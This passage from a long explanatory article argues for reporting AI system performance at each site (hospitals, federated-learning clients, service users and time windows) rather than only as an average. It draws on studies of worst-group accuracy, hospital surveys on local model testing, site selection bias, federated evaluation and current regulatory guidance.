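| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of reporting to ten datasets with differences that arise in real use. The measure varies with the purpose. For satellite images, it is accuracy in the region where the model does worst, and for product reviews, it is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. A model that predicted star ratings from the reviews was right 71.9% of the time on average, but only 53.8% of the time for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. For tumour images, the measure is accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training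 data, which was 70.3%, compared with 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals.

Group DRO mostly failed to improve these results. It raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% in detecting abusive comments, where the groups were known in advance and appeared in the training data. But it made no clear difference for the reviews or the tumour images, where the models were tested on new reviewers and a new hospital. A model trained to perform well at a hospital group's current worst site may therefore not perform well at the next site that installs it.

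Koh and colleagues link worst-group accuracy to the study of tail risk. If a model performs adequately on every subset of cases above a certain size, it also does so on any named group that large, so in principle the analyst doesn't need to know the groups. This doesn't work when each result is either a hit or a miss. If a system misses 16% of sepsis cases, the worst tenth of those cases are all misses, and sensitivity among them is zero however good the system is otherwise. To get useful information about the tail, the analyst must first group patients by hospital or in some other meaningful way.

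### The worst tenth of clients in federated learning

Reporting on the worst-performing sites is most routine in federated learning, in which hospitals, phones or other "clients" train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central computer. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them. The server usually gives more weight to clients with more data, so the shared model can perform poorly for the others.

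Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed a way to adjust this. If Fⱼ is the loss at client j and wⱼ its usual weight, their method minimises

sum over j of wⱼFⱼ^(q+1) / (q + 1)

When q is 0, this is the ordinary weighted average. As q rises, clients with large losses have more influence. If the loss is 0.8 at one client and 0.2 at another with the same weight, a small change in the first loss counts four times as much as the same change in the second when q is 1, and 16 times as much when q is 2. With a very large q, only the worst client matters.

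The researchers reported average accuracy for all clients, for the worst tenth and for the best tenth. On data from a sensor network that classified passing vehicles, the new method raised accuracy in the worst tenth from 43.0% to 69.9%. The overall average rose only from 87.3% to 87.7%, and the best tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%. Anyone who saw only the overall average would have concluded that the method made little difference.

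*FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) also reports both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst tenth of clients. Its method keeps the ordinary combined update whenever that update helps every client enough, and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to do so. In tests on 18 combinations of dataset, participation rate and difference between clients, the method ranked first for overall accuracy in all 18 and for worst-tenth accuracy in nearly all.

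*When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) reports the average accuracy, the worst client's accuracy and the gap between them. It finds that large pretrained models can widen this gap when clients' data differ extremely. Each experiment used only one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Relative improvements at the worst sites need particular care, because even a large one can leave a site with a useless model. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that its method raised accuracy in the worst tenth of clients by 221.5% over the next-best method on one set of images. An increase from 5% to 16% would be about that large. The same study describes a model whose results looked similar across clients because accuracy was close to zero for most of them, so a small spread is good only when accuracy is also acceptable.

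### Users and time windows in cloud services

Engineers who run online services face the same problem with availability, the share of time or requests for which a service works. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google changed its availability measure for Gmail, Google Drive and similar products. A common measure, the share of requests that succeed, is a case-weighted average, so heavy users dominate it. In one large group of users, 1% made 62% of all requests.

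The bias can exaggerate a failure as well as hide one. At one customer with more than 100,000 users, the share of successful requests dropped sharply even though most users had no problem. A few people had connected an outside program that couldn't handle large mailboxes and kept repeating its failed requests.

Google's replacement counts minutes instead of requests. If a user's request succeeds, the service counts as up for that user until the next request, and if it fails, the service counts as down. Long gaps between requests, more than 30 minutes for Gmail, don't count at all. The new measure is

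user-uptime = total up minutes across users / total up and down minutes across users

A program that repeats a failed request a thousand times in a minute therefore adds no more downtime than a person who tries once.

The engineers also look for the worst period of each length, from one minute to a month or quarter. In one month, Drive and the messaging product Hangouts had the same availability, 99.972% on the paper's adjusted scale. Hangouts had one bad episode of about four hours, while Drive had many short interruptions. Fixing the cause of that episode would have improved Hangouts, but Drive's interruptions would have continued month after month until engineers found what caused them.

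### The worst result is partly chance

Some sites will score low by chance even when all sites perform equally well. Suppose each hospital in the even group has 40 cases a year. On average, the lowest hospital will record about 73% and the worst tenth about 74%. Three or four of the 20 hospitals will record less than 80%, about as many as truly fall below that level in the uneven group. With so few cases, a raw count of hospitals below the standard can't distinguish the two groups.

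The uneven group's minimum of 40%, by contrast, would almost never occur by chance if the true sensitivity were 84.25%. A report can show this by printing the observed lower tail beside the one expected from chance alone. Here the worst tenth of sites is at 55%, compared with an expected 74%.

The lowest-scoring hospitals may just have been unlucky, so the report should also give their results on new cases from the next quarter or year.

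Chance probably also widens the range of accuracy across clients in federated learning. In a study by Li and colleagues, accuracy on a collection of tweets averaged 15.9% for the worst tenth of clients and exactly 100% for the best tenth. Some clients may have had very few test examples, which would make extreme scores more likely.

### Redrawing the sites

A manager can improve the worst reported result by merging sites, without changing the system. Suppose the uneven group reports results for four regions of five hospitals each. The table shows two ways to divide the hospitals into regions.

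| Region | First map | Result | Second map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 80% | 40, 70, 70, 90, 90 | 72% |
| South | 70, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 86% | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90% |
| East | 70, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 86% | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90% |
| West | 85, 85, 85, 85, 85 | 85% | 85, 85, 85, 85, 85 | 85% |

The mean is 84.25% whether hospitals are reported separately or grouped into regions using either map, but the minimum and the share below the 80% standard change. When hospitals are reported separately, the minimum is 40% and 15% of them are below the standard. With the first map, the minimum is 80% and no region is below the standard. With the second, the minimum is 72% and one region in four is below the standard.

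Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Researchers noticed it in census data in 1934, and the geographer Stan Openshaw later described it in detail. Results can change with the size of the areas (the scale effect), as in going from hospitals to regions. They can also change with the position of the boundaries when the size stays the same (the zoning effect), as in going from the first map to the second.

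Any choice of site boundaries affects the results, but some choices are easier to defend. A site should be the smallest unit at which someone can switch the system off, repair it or change its threshold, provided it has enough cases to measure performance. The group reporting the figures should set the boundaries before the results come in. If two hospitals merge, the group should report them separately for another year, so readers can tell whether a change in the figures reflects a change in performance or only the combining of the two hospitals' data.

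Leaving sites out has a similar effect to merging them, and there is often a good reason for it. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) studied predictions of death in hospital. They treated a hospital as a separate client only if at least 100 of its patients had died, because fewer deaths would have been too few for a meaningful test. The rule selected 49 of 207 American hospitals, with 61% of the patient stays. The lowest score among those 49 would not cover the other 158. In a further test, the researchers pooled those 158 into one extra client, which included their records but gave only a single result for all of them.

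A report should state how many sites have no results. If three of 20 measured hospitals are below the standard and five more have no results, the share of failing hospitals is between 12% (3 of 25) and 32% (8 of 25).

### Whether protecting the worst site lowers the average

Training a model for its worst group can make it slightly worse for everyone else. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by one to four points compared with ordinary training. For a hospital group with 2,000 sepsis cases a year, a three-point loss of sensitivity would mean 60 more missed cases, a serious harm to accept if the worst site is tiny.

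Results for the worst sites should be reported alongside the average, not instead of it, because judging systems only by their worst site leads to absurd choices. By that measure, a system with a sensitivity of 41% at all 20 hospitals would beat the uneven one, even though it would miss nearly four times as many cases.

Improving the worst results does not always lower the average, however. The worst tenth of the vehicle sensors gained 27 points with no loss on average. On artificial data, the same method raised the worst tenth from 18.8% to 31.1%, while the average fell from 80.8% to 79.0%. Reporting the worst site also does not require anyone to retrain the model. If a hospital's results are poor because its laboratory sends values in the wrong units, correcting the units raises both the minimum and the average. In the uneven group, bringing the three weak hospitals up to 80% would raise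 the mean from 84.25% to 87.25%.

### Failures inside a site

A hospital's overall figure can hide a weak ward, such as the intensive-care unit where the sepsis model BIAlert did worst, or a weak shift. Suppose a system catches 90% of sepsis cases during the day, when three quarters of them occur, and 50% at night. The hospital's sensitivity is then 80%, which just meets the standard. Google's search for the worst window suits this problem, though a small hospital would have to combine many nights to have enough cases.

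*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) found that a model shared by five care units of one hospital performed unevenly across them. Its AUROC was lowest in general medicine, the unit with the highest death rate. General medicine was also one of the two smallest units, while the emergency department supplied most of the training data. Small size alone does not explain the result, since the model did better in cardiology, a unit of similar size.

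The group a model fails on may not match any ward, shift or other category in the records. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung already showed one. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore worked worse for untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

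The researchers describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test images accordingly. This showed that a model for hip fractures caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, though the test images included only 38 subtle fractures. An expert can also look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. Or a program can sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. Clustering failed to separate the known subtypes in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

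Missing records remain an obstacle because splitting results by recorded categories can't reveal failures caused by unrecorded differences in how staff took the images (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). *Beyond Metadata* (2026) looks for hidden groups in medical images when the information needed to define them is incomplete or missing.

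Dividing the data further soon leaves too few cases in each part. If 20 hospitals each have 40 cases, five wards and three shifts, there are 300 combinations of hospital, ward and shift, with fewer than three cases in each on average. A hospital group can instead combine cases from the same type of ward, or the same shift, across all its hospitals. That would reveal a system that works badly on surgical wards in general, but not one that fails only on a single hospital's surgical ward.

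### A specimen report

The fictional Eastmere hospital group uses a fictional sepsis program, Harbourlight 4, at 24 hospitals. Twenty of them have 40 sepsis cases each and results that match those of the uneven group. Eastmere's annual report fits in one table.

| Harbourlight 4 at Eastmere hospitals | Result for the year |
|---|---|
| **Average** | |
| Sensitivity at measured hospitals | 84% (674 of 800 cases; 95% interval 82% to 87%) |
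| Positive predictive value | 25% overall; 9% at the lowest hospital |
| **Spread** | |
| Median hospital | 90% |
| Between-site standard deviation, sampling noise removed | About 11 points; about 3 without Hospital T |
| **Tail** | |
| Lowest hospital | Hospital T, 40% (16 of 40 cases) |
| Worst tenth of hospitals | 55%; chance alone would give about 74% |
| Hospitals below the 80% standard | 3 of 20 measured |
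| Probability of being below 80% | Hospital T, over 99%; Hospitals R and S, 95% each |
| The same three hospitals in the following quarter | 57% (17 of 30 cases) |
| **Inside the hospitals** | |
| Day and night | 86% (482 of 560) and 80% (192 of 240) |
| Lowest type of ward, all hospitals combined | Surgical, 71% (64 of 90) |
| **Not measured** | |
| Hospitals without a usable result | 4 of 24: two with fewer than ten cases, one without record review, one newly connected |
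| Possible range of hospitals below 80% | 3 to 7 of 24 |
| **Site boundaries** | One site per hospital, fixed before the year began; no mergers |

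## Who can see results at each site, and who must look

To fill in a table like Eastmere's, someone needs both the system's alerts and the patients' diagnoses from every hospital. Often no single organisation has both. The vendor of a sepsis system may receive alert counts from hundreds of hospitals without learning which patients had sepsis. Each hospital can find that out from its own records, but it doesn't see other hospitals' results and may have only a few cases.

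Suppose the number of alerts halves at one of a vendor's 50 hospitals. The vendor can see that the other 49 are unchanged, but can't tell whether the system is missing patients or the hospital is treating fewer of them. Staff at the hospital know that the system missed two of the last four sepsis cases. A system with 85% sensitivity would miss two or more of four cases by chance about one time in nine, so they have little reason to suspect the software. Someone with both pieces of information would have a much better reason to investigate.

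Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describe a similar divide across the AI industry. Their report for NIST draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Developers have only partial information once a system is in use, and the true outcomes needed to check it are often late, costly to obtain or missing. Sharing activity logs can also be legally difficult, because they may contain personal data and vendors may have promised their business customers privacy.

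The divide is narrower in some industries. A retailer's head office has the forecasts and the sales figures for all its shops, and the owner of a fleet of wind farms has each farm's forecast and metered output. These companies can calculate results for each site without asking anyone for data. (Even a retailer has a blind spot, since sales figures don't show how much milk customers would have bought after the shelf was empty.)

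### How many hospitals check their models

The best evidence on who checks results at each site comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises an analysis of the 2023 answers led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

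Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive models by 2024, and that 82% of those users had checked the accuracy of at least some of them. The previous year's 61% appears to count only hospitals that had checked most or all of their models, so it isn't comparable with the 82%. By that stricter standard, Chang and colleagues found a rise from 63% to 71%.

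| Share of user hospitals that had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 63% | 71% |
| Members of multi-hospital systems | 66% | 76% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Critical access hospitals | 59% | 59% |
| All except critical access hospitals | 63% | 74% |
| Customers of the leading record-software vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% |

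In each of these comparisons, the group that was already ahead made all the progress. The small declines may be due to chance, since only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive models.

The figures for hospital systems may also be too high. The survey asked what share of models the respondent had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". A system with nine hospitals could run one test on their combined records, and all nine could truthfully answer yes. So we can't tell from the 76% how many of those hospitals had a result of their own. An independent hospital has no sister hospitals to pool records with, so if it answered yes, it is more likely to have tested the model on its own patients.

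In 2024, 15% of hospitals that used models answered "don't know" to the survey's question about accuracy, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about 3% said that nobody had evaluated any of their models. Accountability for evaluation was often shared, with 74% naming more than one person or group and a quarter naming four.

Money and expertise explain part of the pattern. Hospitals with higher margins and hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test their models locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Building a model and testing one require similar skills. But 80% of hospitals that use predictive models get at least some of them from the company that supplies their record software. Nong warns that rural and other poorly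 resourced hospitals buy "off the shelf" models that may have been designed for very different patients.

### The sites that get measured are not typical

If well-resourced hospitals do most of the testing, published results describe them better than they do other hospitals. The clearest measurement of how misleading this can be comes from an energy-saving programme. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined Opower, a company that mailed American households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 58 utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households.

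The reports cut electricity use by an average of about 1.7% in the first ten trials, but only 1.26% in the next 101. The first ten had looked like a sound basis for a forecast because they covered 508,000 households across the country. Allcott tried two methods of adjusting the early results for differences between households, such as whether they had electric heating. The forecasts were still 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, an overestimate of a third to a half. In a nationwide programme, that error would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

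Forecasts for individual sites did even worse. Across the 101 later trials, the predicted savings had no positive correlation with the actual ones.

The early trials had better results than later ones, though nobody had rigged them. Utilities with wealthier and more environmentally minded customers adopted the programme sooner, and those customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to save, and extended the programme to others later. The differences Allcott could measure between utilities explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. A hospital group that adjusts early results for bed numbers and patients' ages might likewise remove only part of the error.

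Hospitals that take part in medical research differ from the rest as well. Allcott found that 1,722 of 4,653 American hospitals had hosted a drug trial and 1,265 a trial of a procedure. These hospitals were larger, more urban and better equipped, and fewer of their patients died of heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. Such differences can affect the results of treatment. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

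Early results can also understate an AI system's performance. The updated Epic sepsis model ranked patients least accurately at two academic hospitals with complex cases, so a study confined to such hospitals could have made it look worse than it is elsewhere. A buyer who knows only that the tested sites are unusual can't tell whether to adjust the average up or down. The buyer can ask the vendor for a list of all the sites that use the system, with the tested ones marked, and check whether any tested site resembles its own.

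### The argument for testing everywhere

One response is to require a test at every site. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) object to the usual practice of testing a model on one or a few outside datasets and then treating it as safe to use anywhere. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. Even a representative dataset can't show how staff at a particular hospital will respond to the model's alerts.

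One proposal is that each hospital first run the model on its past records, then run it silently on current patients and compare its output with what happened. The hospital can use data from the silent period to fine-tune the model before switching it on, and should repeat the test regularly afterwards. Engineers in other industries already monitor and retrain their models this way.

Nigam Shah, a co-author, made a related argument a year earlier in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). Shah distinguishes models based purely on biology, which should work everywhere, from models that depend on how a hospital operates. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital should not be expected to work identically in Palo Alto and Mumbai, and Shah would be suspicious if it did. Forcing it to could make it mediocre everywhere. Vendors nevertheless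 have a financial reason to build one model and sell it many times. Shah would prefer hospitals to share "recipes", meaning instructions and software that let each one train and test its own model.

The distinction between biological and operational models is useful, but few models are purely biological. A chest X-ray, for example, contains traces of the scanner as well as showing the patient's lungs. Shah puts sepsis models in the operational group, which fits the large differences between hospitals in the Epic studies. Shah wants hospitals to test every model they buy or build, so the distinction affects what results they should expect more than whether they should test.

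Other researchers defend outside tests. *From bedside to bench* calls them essential for any tool used beyond the place where it was developed, but adds that no tool is ever fully validated. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) say in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that this is because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and over time. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the middle position that the testing required depends on where a model will be used and what its errors could do. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can concentrate on local tests, while a model meant for many hospitals also needs tests across institutions.

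These positions conflict less than the title of Youssef and colleagues' article suggests, because the two kinds of test inform different decisions. A hospital choosing between five products can't install all of them, so it needs results from elsewhere to draw up a shortlist. Before it starts using one, it needs a result from its own patients. Fine-tuning makes this local test more important, because a result for one hospital's copy of a model is weaker evidence about another's.

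The more serious objection to testing everywhere is that the hospitals least likely to have tested their models often have the fewest staff to do it. Many also have too few cases to detect anything but a very large drop in performance.

### When a local test is worth its cost

A local test costs money, and it has no benefit if the hospital would have made the same decision without it. Let q be the share of sites where the system does more harm than good, H the yearly loss from leaving it on at such a site, and c the yearly cost of testing one site. If the test is always right and the alternative is to use the system everywhere, testing pays when

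qH > c

Suppose leaving a harmful system on costs a hospital $500,000 a year. A test is then worth up to $10,000 per hospital if the system does harm at one hospital in 50, and up to $100,000 if it does harm at one in five. But nobody knows the actual rate until someone has tested a fair number of typical sites.

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, ran into this difficulty with a real tool. Some AI programs search medical records by converting each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looking for similar lists. Mikkelsen studied a correction to these embeddings that requires no retraining. In the main analysis, it helped in six configurations and did harm in seven. If B is the average benefit where the correction helps and H is now the average harm where it doesn't, then, ignoring costs, applying it everywhere is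 worthwhile when the probability that it helps is above

p* = H / (B + H)

The threshold was 0.50 in the main analysis, which means the benefit and harm were about equal in size. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 across six settings of the correction.

Applying the threshold requires knowing how often the correction helps. Mikkelsen looked at 55 published systems and found that nobody had tested any of them with the correction. Benchmark results weren't a safe substitute for such tests. One configuration that did worse with the correction on a benchmark did better with it in all four tests on records from two American academic centres.

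A local test made the correction worth trying even when it was unlikely to help. If users applied the correction only where the test was favourable, the probability of it helping needed to be only 0.21 with a test on one set of conditions, and 0.07 with a test on six. But a test on ten local documents would approve about two thirds of the harmful cases (specificity 0.33), compared with about 3% for a test on 75 documents (specificity 0.97).

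Mikkelsen concludes that local measurement is necessary when nobody can otherwise tell beforehand whether a site will benefit. The study covers one narrow adjustment, so its thresholds don't apply to sepsis alerts, but the condition for requiring local measurement does. For most AI systems now in hospitals, the published evidence doesn't show beforehand whether a particular site will benefit, because so few studies report results for each site.

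### The argument for shared testing

Much of the cost of a test is the same whether one hospital uses it or 50 do. Someone has to define sepsis, write the programs that extract the records and decide how to analyse the results. Suppose this work costs $100,000 and running the finished test costs $5,000 per hospital. Fifty hospitals would spend $5.25 million in total if each started from nothing, but $350,000 if they shared the preparation. Sharing also lets each hospital compare its results with those of the other 49 and gives them enough data for a multilevel model.

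A professional body could organise AI testing across hospitals. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* presents the hospital network in the association's quality registries as a base for this testing. The association has a stake in that conclusion, but such registries do already have relationships with many hospitals.

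Hospitals can save money by sharing a centrally designed test, but the data have to come from each site. Doctors at each hospital may still have to read patients' records to establish who had sepsis. If "central" testing means that one laboratory runs the model on one collection of records, it will miss faults in individual hospitals' data connections.

### Sending the model to the data

Federated evaluation lets hospitals join a shared test without handing over patients' records. The coordinator sends every hospital a testing program and a common definition of sepsis, and either sends the same model or relies on the copy already installed there. Each hospital runs the program on its own computers and returns a few totals: how many patients had sepsis, how many of those the system flagged, and how many other patients it flagged. The coordinator can use these totals to calculate each hospital's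 sensitivity and PPV, the portfolio average and the between-site standard deviation. The organisers of the brain-tumour competition used this approach at most of their 32 institutions. Federated evaluation also avoids the distortion of a pooled AUROC, because each hospital calculates its own AUROC.

Some privacy protections can undo these benefits. In secure aggregation, each hospital encrypts its totals so that the coordinator can read only their sum. This protects patients' records, but the coordinator is left with a portfolio average again. Rules that suppress small counts in published tables have a similar effect, because they remove the small hospitals first.

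If the main concern is embarrassing the hospitals rather than breaching patients' privacy, the coordinator can publish results under code letters and tell each hospital only its own letter. Someone must still keep a list of which letter belongs to which hospital so that poor results can be followed up.

Federated evaluation also makes mistakes harder to investigate. A coordinator who sees a sensitivity of 40% can't open the records to find out whether the system failed or the hospital applied the definition of sepsis incorrectly. Staff at the hospital have to check, so even a shared test requires a competent person at each site.

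### What the rules ask for

Among current rules and guidance, reporting standards for researchers deal most directly with differences between sites. TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist published in 2023, covers prediction models developed or tested on data from several hospitals, practices or countries. It asks researchers to explain how they handled differences between them and to report how performance varied. The more general TRIPOD+AI checklist, from 2024, asks for results on such variation only if the researchers examined it, so a study that reports just an average can still comply. Journals can require either checklist, but neither is law, and most hospitals that use an AI system never publish a study of it.

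The Food and Drug Administration regulates many medical AI products in the United States. Its main recent document on how they perform in everyday use, *Request For Public Comment* (2025), is for discussion only and creates no duties. In it, the agency acknowledges that standard tests before release can't predict how a system will behave in changing conditions. It asks companies and hospitals how they measure performance, what data they use and what prompts a closer look, but not whether they calculate results for each site.

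The agency's main concern is drift, a change in performance over time. It lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure among the causes, but all of these also differ between hospitals at any given time. A company that looks only for drift could miss a hospital where the system has never worked.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance for hospitals written with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a product and whether they can test it locally, and should name the people responsible for monitoring it. A summary in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) includes the instruction to "test on local data".

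The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance comes closer than the FDA document to recommending results by site, but it isn't binding either. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe the recommendations as voluntary, and CHAI expects organisations to interpret them flexibly to suit their own context. A health system with nine hospitals could therefore count one test on its combined records as local testing.

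The guidance also recommends that hospitals report AI safety incidents confidentially to independent bodies, without identifying details. Confidentiality may encourage hospitals to report. But if the reports omit the hospital's name, a body that receives 20 reports of missed sepsis can't tell whether they came from 20 hospitals or from one.

The European Union's AI Act is the only legally binding one of these documents. Its monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and safety components in the electricity supply, but not systems that forecast a shop's sales. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks and serious incidents.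 The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

The Act gives duties to both parties that hold the data, but doesn't fully connect those duties. Article 72 mentions users as a possible source of data without expressly requiring a hospital to send the vendor its patients' outcomes. Neither article requires results for each site. The instructions that come with a system must state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people, but hospitals aren't groups of people in that sense. A vendor could plausibly meet these requirements with an average over all its European customers, unless a regulator asked for more.

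Rao and colleagues assign no duties in their NIST report on monitoring. They list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among the questions their workshops left open, along with who should fix a problem once someone finds it. They sort monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to whether it is secure, and none is about differences between sites.

A contract can require what these documents leave out. New York's agreement with ShotSpotter required the company to meet a target in each borough, which is how the police learned of Manhattan's poor results. A hospital group could require its vendor to supply monthly alert counts, missing inputs and software versions for every hospital, and require each hospital to supply its confirmed cases. The group should also name a person who will combine the vendor's and hospitals' data and has the authority to switch the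 system off. Choosing the measure needs as much care as choosing the site. New York's formula, for example, counted every alert as a real shooting.
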